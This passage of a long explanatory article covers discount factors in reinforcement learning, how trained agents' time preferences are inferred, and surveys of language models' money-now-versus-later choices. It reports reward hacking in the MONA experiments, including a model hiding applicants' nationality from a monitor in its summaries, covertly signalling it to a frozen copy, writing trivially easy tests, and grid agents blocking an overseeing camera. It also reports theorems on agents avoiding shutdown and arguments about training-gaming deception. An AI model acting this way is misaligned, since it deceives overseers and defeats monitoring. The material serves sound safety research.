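| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
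| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Slightly lowering γ for the repetition penalty helped, but lowering it for correctness did not. With γ for correctness at 0.99, the model did worse on all three tests than it had before reinforcement learning.

The low γ also changed how the model reasoned. As Yeo and colleagues lowered the γ for correctness, the model wrote "alternatively" more often, which they took as a sign that it was switching to another approach. It abandoned approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only a few tokens just before the correct answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible.

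The two uses of discounting differ because of the factor γᵗ, which most policy-gradient code leaves out. In an answer of T tokens, the discounted return from token t is the final reward multiplied by γᵀ⁻ᵗ. Restoring the factor γᵗ changes this multiplier to γᵀ for every token. Apart from its treatment of formatting and final-answer tokens, Ayoub's method therefore follows the gradient of a true discounted objective. Yeo's method uses the update without γᵗ, which Nota and Thomas showed need not be the gradient of any function. The answers in Ayoub's experiments were also much shorter than in Yeo's, so the missing factor may not explain the whole difference in results.

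### Discounting per turn

A model that uses tools or plays a game works in turns, writing a message, receiving a result, and writing again. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for such agents, distinguishes three ways to define an action: as a single token, as everything the model writes in one turn, or as the whole interaction. If each turn is one action, γ applies once per turn, and even with γ = 0.9, a reward ten turns away keeps about 35% of its value.

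Liu and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, that had to guess a number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model received feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. As they lowered γ, the agent's average number of turns fell toward 5.6, which they describe as the optimum because it is the base-2 logarithm of 50. A perfect binary search, which always halves the remaining range, needs at most six guesses and 4.9 on average. In their sample games, the agent trained with γ = 0.9 had learned binary search, while the one trained with γ = 0.999 used all ten attempts and repeated a guess.

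Succeeding on the sixth turn instead of the tenth raises the discounted reward by 52 per cent at γ = 0.9, but by only 0.4 per cent at γ = 0.999. Liu and colleagues attribute the second agent's failure to this weak incentive. But binary search would have won within ten attempts every time, so it is also the best strategy at γ = 0.999 or even at 1. The second agent did badly even on the objective it was trained on, which suggests that the lower γ also made a good strategy easier to learn.

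GRPO, a common training method for language models, doesn't support this kind of discounting. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and sets each answer's advantage to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Designers usually treat an interaction with several turns as one action, so every turn gets the same advantage and γ is in effect 1. To compare individual turns in the same way, the agent would have to sample several continuations from every turn, and the number of samples would grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead calculate a discounted return for each turn and normalise the returns over the whole batch. They note that designers who use GRPO often adjust the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient.

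However, their claim that GRPO removes the incentive to finish quickly is too strong. Ayoub and colleagues also used GRPO, and they created this incentive by reducing each answer's score according to its length. A designer could do the same for a whole interaction by multiplying its score by γ raised to the number of turns, though GRPO would still give every turn the same credit.

### Longer tasks and undiscounted credit

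Binary search is both the fastest and the most reliable way to guess the number, so a preference for fewer turns does no harm there. In longer tasks, a turn that makes no visible progress may still be necessary. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer applications. One task is to move a wake-up alarm to an earlier time and switch off all the others. The agent may first have to read the list of alarms, even though reading it doesn't change any of them.

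AppWorld runs a set of checks to determine whether a task is complete. ProCredit runs these checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that pass. With γ = 1, the return from a turn is its own reward plus the return from the next turn, so a turn that only reads information, and earns no reward, gets the same credit as the turn that follows it. With γ = 0.95, it would get 5 per cent less. A reward 20 turns later would have 36 per cent of its full weight, and a reward 40 turns later would have 13 per cent.

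Ma and colleagues found that discounting these returns made the agent's attempts shorter but also made it fail hard tasks. Undiscounted returns worked better for all three model sizes they tested. They also compared ProCredit with GiGPO, which was given the same progress rewards but compares turns that reach the same state. GiGPO's default γ is 0.95. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the standard test set, by number of model parameters.

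| | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for the outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

GiGPO and ProCredit differ in more than the discount factor γ, but Ma and colleagues attribute GiGPO's low scores for the two larger models to its default γ.

An agent can also learn which turns mattered without discounting the task's reward. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep γ at 1 and use the second decay setting in generalised advantage estimation, λ, which does not change the objective. They apply λ once per turn instead of once per token. For a 500-token turn with λ at 0.95, per-token decay would leave less than a hundred-billionth of the signal from the next turn, while per-turn decay leaves 95 per cent.

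They chose this scale after examining a critic's estimates in 2,048 attempts at search tasks. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variation in estimated value. Their method calculates an advantage for each turn, then adjusts it up or down for individual tokens without changing the turn's average. It outperformed the comparison methods on search, tool-use and automation tasks.

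Ren and colleagues also prove that at γ = 1 an interaction has the same return whether an action is defined as a token or a turn. Below 1, a discount per token penalises long messages, while a discount per turn penalises only the number of messages. The number-guessing game used a discount per turn, so it did not reward shorter thinking before each guess.

### A price or a training aid

When γ sets how much accuracy to trade for shorter outputs, it reflects the designer's preference, which fits the view that γ belongs to the task. At γ = 0.9999, saving 1,000 tokens makes up for a fall in accuracy from 90 to about 81 per cent. An operator who values a correct answer at 100,000 tokens of computation would accept a fall of only about one percentage point for the same saving, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.99999.

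Ayoub and colleagues recommend searching for the lowest γ that does not reduce training accuracy; they did not derive γ from such a price. They want the shortest answers that are still as accurate as possible, and the γ that achieves this depends on the model and the questions. A designer with the same goal could therefore use a different γ for every model.

Yeo's discount on the repetition penalty is there to aid training, not because later repetition matters less. The lower γ helps by concentrating the penalty on the tokens that caused the repetition. *Length Value Model* (2026) is an even clearer case. It trains a model to estimate, at each token, how much text is still to come, and uses γ to make this prediction easier to learn. A discounted count of the remaining tokens stays within fixed limits however long the text is, and it worked better as a training target than the raw length or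 its logarithm.

The evidence for discounting the reward for success as a way to assign credit is weaker. It worked in the number-guessing game, where the quickest strategy was also the most reliable. In Yeo's maths experiments and in AppWorld, it reduced the success rate that the designers wanted to increase. For long tasks like these, rewarding measured progress or applying λ per turn assigns credit better, because neither requires the designer to value a late success less than an early one.

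## What time preference a trained agent has

The discount factor γ is part of the training algorithm. The trained agent may no longer contain it, and may behave more or less patiently than γ suggests. The agent's effective time preference is the trade-off between sooner and later outcomes that its choices reveal, whatever γ its designer used.

### Where γ is after training

A Q-learning agent stores values for its actions, and those values already include discounting. In the task with two loops, an agent trained at γ = 0.8 has learned that going left at the fork is worth 1.49 and going right is worth 1.22. If an engineer later changes γ to 0.99 in the settings, the agent still goes left, because it chooses by comparing these two stored values. It would switch only after further learning had changed them.

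A planner that simulates possible futures before each move applies γ every time it decides, so a new setting can change its next choice. Many planners search only a few steps ahead and use learned values beyond that. Such a planner has two discount factors, one that the engineer can still change and one fixed in the learned values. Fedus and colleagues trained networks that estimate values for many discount factors, so an engineer can choose among them after training.

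PPO uses γ only during training. The finished agent doesn't need the critic, and its policy network contains no γ to read or change. You can't always infer γ from the agent's behavior either, since agents trained with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 both take the right loop. A language model is such a policy network, and its designers usually set γ to 1.

### Why behaviour can differ from γ

Because γ applies per step, a value of 0.99 gives a horizon of seconds to an agent that plays a game and 100 days to an agent that orders stock once a day.

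Episode length also limits how distant a reward can be and still affect training. If episodes in the task with two loops stopped after four steps, an agent with γ = 1 would go left, because the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used this effect to make agents short-sighted, training them with γ = 1 but cutting their experience into sub-episodes, in some runs only one step long.

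An agent that can't observe the time step may err in the other direction. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, and an action gives a reward of −1 immediately and +2 ten steps later. The action is worthwhile except in the last ten steps, when the episode ends before the +2 arrives. An agent that doesn't know the time will probably learn to take the action throughout, so near the end it will accept the −1 for a reward that falls outside the episode.

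Imperfect learning can make an agent look impatient. Suppose γ is 0.999 and the agent chooses between two jobs. The first pays 60 on signing and then 1 per step, for a value of about 1,060. The second pays 1.1 per step, for a value of about 1,100. Value estimates that start at zero grow slowly when γ is high. In the queue task, the uncentered Q-learning agent's estimates had reached only about 55 per cent of the correct level when training stopped. If the agent choosing a job valued the per-step pay at 55 per cent of the correct level, it would estimate the first job at 60 + 550 = 610 and the second at 605. It would therefore take the first job, as it would with a horizon of 550 steps.

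The usual measure of error barely reflects this. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if every value is wrong by the same amount C, the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by only (1 − γ)C. Here, the estimate of the first job's future pay is 450 too low, but the two sides differ by only 0.45. An equal error everywhere would leave the agent's choices unchanged, but the second job's estimate is 495 too low, and the extra 45 is enough to reverse the decision.

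Finally, a designer can use the rewards to make a short-sighted agent act as if it looked ahead. If the agent received its reward of 2 as soon as it turned right at the fork, rather than on the fifth step, it would turn right even at γ = 0.

### What choices reveal about γ

If γ can't be read from the agent, an observer might infer it from what the agent does. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?*, study the easiest case, in which the observer knows the environment, the rewards and the agent's whole policy. Their first example has two options. One pays 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, so its return is 1. The other pays nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so its return is

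γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

The two options have equal value at γ = 1/2, so an agent that takes the immediate payment has a γ of at most 1/2, and one that waits has a γ of at least 1/2. An agent that waits could therefore have a γ of 0.51, with a horizon of two steps, or a γ of 0.9999, with a horizon of 10,000.

In larger tasks, an observed policy is also consistent with a range of γ. Richard Smallwood showed in 1966 that the values of γ from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many ranges, each with its own best policy, and that the policies of neighbouring ranges differ in one state. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use this to find the ends of a range. Their algorithm compares the observed policy with every policy that differs from it in one state, and solves for the γ at which the two are equally good. With 100 states and 10 actions, that takes 900 comparisons, a tiny fraction of the number of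 possible policies.

In one example with four states and two actions, the best policy changes when γ reaches about 0.38 and again at about 0.91. An observer who sees the last of the three policies can conclude that γ is at least 0.91, but only if the agent is exactly optimal. If the agent may fall short of the best return by up to 10 per cent, the same policy fits any γ from 0.09 upwards. Trained agents are rarely optimal in large tasks, so this seriously limits what an observer can infer about γ from one policy.

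Observing more varied choices narrows the range of possible values for an agent's γ. In the two-option example, raising the immediate payment to x moves the switching point to x/(1 + x). An agent that waits when x is 9 but takes the immediate payment when x is 99 has a γ between 0.9 and 0.99. Questionnaires that offer a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later narrow the range in much the same way. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with γ = 0.9 that adapted to 20 successive environments, and intersected the ranges of γ consistent with the agents' behavior in each. In tasks with 10 to 100 states, the final range was never wider than 0.87 to 0.91. However, the agents found the optimal policy in each environment, and the observer knew all the rewards.

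### Patience or a different reward

Usually the observer doesn't know what the agent finds rewarding. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how large this freedom is for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. Pick any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any value v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy π:

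reward(s, a) = λ·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · expected value of v(s′)

Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The missing n numbers are the state values.

Suppose an agent goes right at a fork 73 per cent of the time and λ is 1. Going right must then be worth 1 more than going left, counting both the immediate reward and γ times the value of what follows. The observer can divide that 1 in many ways:

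| Assumed γ | Extra value of the next state after going right | Extra immediate reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −8 |

In the first row the agent values turning right for its own sake, and in the last it gives up 8 now for later reward. To tell them apart, the observer has to change something, such as removing whatever lies at the end of the right-hand path. The agent in the first row would still turn right.

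Economists face the same problem when they estimate people's preferences from choices. Choices alone can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs, a result that *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Many studies therefore assume a discount factor. Researchers can instead look for a circumstance that changes people's future prospects without affecting their current payoffs. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) show that even this evidence may leave several possible discount factors, though only finitely many.

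Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching agents pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. But the observer must know the discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that when several experts share a reward but their horizons are unknown, the set of rewards that fit the experts' behavior grows.

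The γ that works best in an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm is not necessarily the agent's own. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) report in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a horizon shorter than the true one often recovers the reward more accurately. They attribute this to a short horizon limiting overfitting when data is scarce, the same reason Jiang and colleagues gave for planning with a low γ.

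An observer may also be wrong to assume that the agent discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit on the step after that is 30. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and so buys the membership. Once at the gym, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, and so goes home. No exponential discounter with these rewards would buy the membership and then leave, so an observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to explain the behaviour with a different reward, perhaps for owning a membership. Skalse and Abate prove that for non-exponential discounters, even unlimited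 observations of behaviour can be insufficient to identify the best policy for the true reward.

### Immediate reward and an outer selection loop

An agent trained with γ = 0 should ignore the future entirely. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether it does. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did on the previous step:

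| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, and cooperating always earns 1 more on the next. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time and earn −0.5 per step, while one with γ above 0.5 should cooperate and earn 0. The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and a simple policy-gradient algorithm adjusted it using immediate reward only.

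On its own, this algorithm almost never produced cooperation. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward on the last of those T steps. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the inner algorithm still had γ = 0. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and smaller T.

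Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when selection depends on a single reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. Selection then copies the cooperators. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with one that adjusted the policy to raise total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for T above 1. This suggests that a longer outer horizon and the correlation between successive actions are separate causes of cooperation.

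The correlation can mislead an agent even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It estimated the value of cooperating mostly from periods when it had been cooperating, and the value of defecting mostly from periods when it had been defecting, so the two estimates stayed close. An observer who applied the elicitation method to these agents would infer a γ of at least 0.5.

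They also simulated a news recommender in which showing a topic increased a user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions improve faster, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the audience faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent.

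A remedy called context swapping rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most versions of the small test but did not work for the recommender.

The simulations show that γ = 0 in the inner algorithm isn't enough to make an agent short-sighted. They include a long-term gain by design, and the first uses about the simplest possible policy, so they don't show how often selection produces far-sighted agents in real products. A company that trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the most subscribers a year later also runs an outer loop, though choosing once among ten candidates applies much less selection pressure than the experiments did.

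### Power-seeking at different discount factors

Safety researchers care about an agent's horizon because control over its surroundings usually pays off later. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

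V* is the highest achievable discounted return, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

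Some of their theorems hold for every γ. If one action offers a copy of all the options another offers, and perhaps more, then it is optimal at least as often as the other when the rewards are shuffled among states. This requires a close symmetry between the two sets of options, which real environments seldom have. The theorems that apply more widely assume that the agent maximises average reward. Such an agent tends to avoid any single state it can't leave, and shutdown is usually such a state. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, because the agent can then end up in thousands of other states.

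A small example shows how optimal behavior depends on γ. An agent can shut down, which gives a fixed reward on every step from then on, or walk down a corridor for n steps and settle in the best of three final states. If all rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal with probability 1/2 − γⁿ/4.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ approaching 1 |
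|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 1 step | 50% | 27.5% | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Corridor of 100 steps | 50% | 50.0% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 25% |

An agent with γ = 0 has no tendency to avoid shutdown, and one with γ = 0.9 has almost none when the alternatives are 100 steps away. Turner and colleagues prove that power varies continuously with γ, so an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains it at values of γ close enough to 1. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

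An action that leads to more power also isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example at γ = 1 in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of the random reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, which a few very good outcomes can raise.

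The theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and they give equal weight to every permutation of the rewards. Designers don't pick rewards at random, so a result about "most reward functions" doesn't predict how any particular system will behave. A policy network that doesn't contain γ may or may not have learned to keep options open, regardless of what the optimal policy for its training γ would have done.

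### Optimising one step at a time

A designer could set γ to 0 to remove these incentives, but the agent would then be useless for most tasks that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval

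Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. The agent gets no credit for what happens after the action, so its foresight has to come from the overseer. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved high reward for a later one.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

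- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests.
- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, past a monitor that looked for mentions of it. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to how well the model did.
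- **Boxes and a camera.** In a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards.

For the third setting, Heath reports figures for neural-network agents, taken from the original project's released data. Agents given ordinary training blocked the camera 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. Agents trained with MONA blocked it 0 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

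Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps the agent optimised over in the grid. With accurate approval, the agent could do the task with a horizon of one step, and it hacked again when the horizon was long. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking.

The approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to covertly pass applicants' nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned. Approval from a person who judges whether a plan seems good avoids this, but it also rules out plans whose value the person can't see. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first thought was a blunder and which MONA would probably never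 have taught.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as code that returns hard-coded answers to the tests, so the designer has to make steps short enough for the overseer to judge. The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because of the loss in performance, and presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

An overseer's judgement is expensive, so a developer would probably train a second model to supply it. Heath tried this in the grid. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did what the designer intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have failed because it had too little training rather than because the learned approval was poor. Since the agent rarely finished the task, the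 fact that it never blocked the camera is also weak evidence that it wouldn't cheat.

### Outcomes after the episode

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A language model trained only to predict the next token still writes coherent paragraphs. If developers give a model a stable character, the model may pursue aims that its reinforcement learning never rewarded.

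This leads to an argument that a trained system might care about outcomes beyond its training episode. Training scores only what happens within the episode. Suppose one coding agent has learned to aim at passing the current tests, and another at keeping the software in good order for years. If both write the same code during training, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first. After deployment, only the second has a reason to accept a worse result today for a better one next year. Lowering γ doesn't necessarily separate them, because they may still behave the same way during training.

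In the version that worries safety researchers most, the system does well in training because it expects that doing so will preserve its long-term goal until it can pursue that goal. Heath cites Evan Hubinger and colleagues' analysis of this kind of deception as one reason for short-sighted training.

The main reply is that reinforcement learning does not directly train agents towards such goals. Training discourages concern for the distant future whenever it reduces the agent's reward within an episode, so the concern can survive only where it leaves that reward unchanged or increases it. How often that happens depends on which goals neural networks learn most readily, which neither γ nor the length of the episode determines. The cooperating agents of Krueger and colleagues are not evidence for goals of this kind. Where there was an outer loop, it favoured cooperation, and the Q-learning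 agents without one cooperated because the link between successive actions distorted their estimates. Better evidence would be an agent that repeatedly gave up reward within its episode for an outcome after the episode ended, when neither selection nor mistaken estimates could explain the sacrifice.

### The other "time horizon"

In capability tests, a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour time horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes, and its success is little evidence of how it would weigh a benefit next week against a larger one next year. Completing long tasks requires a model to take steps that pay off only later in the task, but this foresight needn't come from a high γ. An agent trained with MONA could have a long time horizon in these tests even though its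 training counted no reward beyond the next step. Conversely, a warehouse controller with γ = 0.9999 looks about 10,000 steps ahead but may be unable to do other tasks that take a person only a minute.

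## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers usually measure a language model's time preference by asking it to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The model answers in text and receives no money, so its answers reveal an effective time preference only if it would make the same trade-off when it acts.

### From choices to a rate

One common questionnaire, by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues, has 27 such choices. In one of them, a person can have $31 today or $85 in seven days. For someone who discounts hyperbolically at a rate k per day, the later payment is worth 85/(1 + 7k) today. This equals $31 when

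k = (85/31 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.25

A person who waits therefore has a k below 0.25, and one who takes the $31 has a k above it. Each item has its own threshold, and the researcher picks the k that is consistent with the most answers.

Under exponential discounting, a model's choices between money now and money later imply an interest rate. If a model chooses $100 now over any amount below $105 in a year, but waits for any amount above that, its implied rate is about 5 per cent a year. Models can give different answers to the same question, and some favour whichever option comes first. Researchers therefore repeat each question, swap the order of the options, and look for the later amount at which the model waits half the time.

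### GPT models in 2023 and 2024

The first results suggested that language models were very impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants who receive tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number 1 to 36 months later. The larger number reflected interest rates from 5 to 200 per cent a year, and the survey covered 22 languages.

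GPT-3.5 chose the later option 22 per cent of the time, and offering more interest made almost no difference. GPT-4 responded to interest but chose the later option only 16 per cent of the time. Its choices implied a discount rate of roughly 170 to 220 per cent a year, depending on the language group. When it had to reason step by step before answering, it chose the later option 34.5 per cent of the time and the rate fell to between 120 and 147 per cent. With dollars instead of tokens, in English and without step-by-step reasoning, its rate was 119 per cent, compared with 4 to 30 per cent for people in earlier dollar studies.

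GPT-4 was somewhat more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future in the present tense. Earlier research had found the same pattern among human speakers, so the model may have learned it from its training text.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. Only three passed a competence test, which required them to prefer some money to none and to value a payment less the later it came. All three discounted more steeply than people.

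### Hyperbolic curves and implied interest rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the shape of the discount curve. The models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for example, money at that delay had a weight of one half.

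A hyperbola closely fitted the weights GPT-4o placed on future outcomes, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. In larger models, hyperbolic fits were better and exponential fits were worse. Mazeika and colleagues left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis. They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the curve's shape, because a hyperbola with a large discount parameter k places almost no weight on next year.

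In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measured the level instead. They told each model it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked every question 20 times, reversing the options in half the repetitions, and found the interest rate that best matched the choices. A reliability score of 1 means the model chose exactly as someone with that rate would. The table shows seven of the 16 models.

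| Model | Implied yearly rate | One-month delay only | Five-year delay only | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 0.84 |

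Newer models tended to be more reliable. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, each of the 15 models tested this way chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time, so they could also do the arithmetic. Giving the user one of 36 names barely changed the implied rate, although a name is a small change to a prompt.

Rates were often highest at the one-month delay. For GPT-4o, a small fixed charge for waiting fits the measured rates better than hyperbolic discounting does. A hyperbola that matched the one-month rate would give about 12 per cent at one year and 10 per cent at five years, but the measured rates were 5.7 and 6.0 per cent. At 6 per cent interest, a chooser should accept about $100.50 in a month instead of $100 now, and GPT-4o's threshold was about $101. The extra 50 cents raises the annual rate a lot over one month and hardly at all over five years. Fish and colleagues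 suggest a cost of this kind, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview once gave a similar reason for choosing $100 now over $105 in a month, saying that $5 wasn't worth the wait and the trouble of keeping track of the payment.

### A patient score on a questionnaire

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, reached the opposite conclusion from the early studies. They gave Kirby's questionnaire to two small open-weight models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, and to versions of Gemini and Claude. They also asked the Qwen models to answer as heroin patients, because Kirby and colleagues had found that such patients discounted more steeply than a control group.

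| | k by default, or in the control group | k as a heroin patient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | – |
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 |

Every model had a k below 0.005, about an eighth to a third of the control group's. The persona raised k by a factor of 1.6, close to the factor of about 2 between the two groups of people.

The models looked much less patient on a second test. For each item, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, and searched for the amount at which the model changed its answer. Qwen3 4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 items. Its median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and above the control group's. Qwen3 8B changed its answer on only 8 items. The median k for those 8 is a poor measure of its patience, because it leaves out the items on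 which no payment in the range changed the answer.

The smaller model did worse when it reasoned before answering, with a switching point on only 10 items. In one case, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, after mentioning possible inflation at an earlier step in the same search. Some of its answers contradicted its reasoning. For example, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait.

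The persona also had the wrong effect when the larger model reasoned before answering. Playing a heroin patient, Qwen3 8B chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original items and explained that waiting would support its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model drew on recovery stories in its training text, which stress self-control, instead of simulating how patients actually choose.

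### Putting the results on one scale

Much of the disagreement over whether language models are "impatient" or "patient" comes from comparing them with different groups of people. The next table converts the published figures into the payment after 117 days, one of the delays used in the questionnaire, that would be worth as much as $100 today.

| Who chose | Published figure | Payment needed after 117 days |
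|---|---|---|
| People in the dollar studies that Goli and Singh cite | 4 to 30% a year | $101 to $109 |
| GPT-5, choosing for a user | 4.9% a year | $102 |
| Qwen3 8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | $119 |
| Qwen3 4B, questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | $129 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, dollars | 119% a year | $129 |
| People in the questionnaire's control group | k = 0.013 | $252 |
| Qwen3 4B, median switching point | k = 0.018 | $311 |

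GPT-4 in 2023 and Qwen3 4B in 2026 required the same payment to wait. Goli and Singh called GPT-4 impatient because people in the studies they cite would have accepted $109 or less, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues called Qwen3 4B patient because their human benchmark implies $252. The questionnaire behind the $252 figure involves small sums, which people discount more steeply than large ones. This may explain part of the difference between the human benchmarks.

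The newer models do also seem to be more patient. GPT-5's implied discount rate is far below GPT-4's, and the models Fish and colleagues tested switched to waiting at sums that GPT-4 would have turned down. But the prompts also differed. Goli and Singh asked the model to imagine being a survey participant, while Fish and colleagues asked it to choose for a user. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated risk and loss differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one. They didn't run that comparison for delays, so the effect of the role on patience is uncertain.

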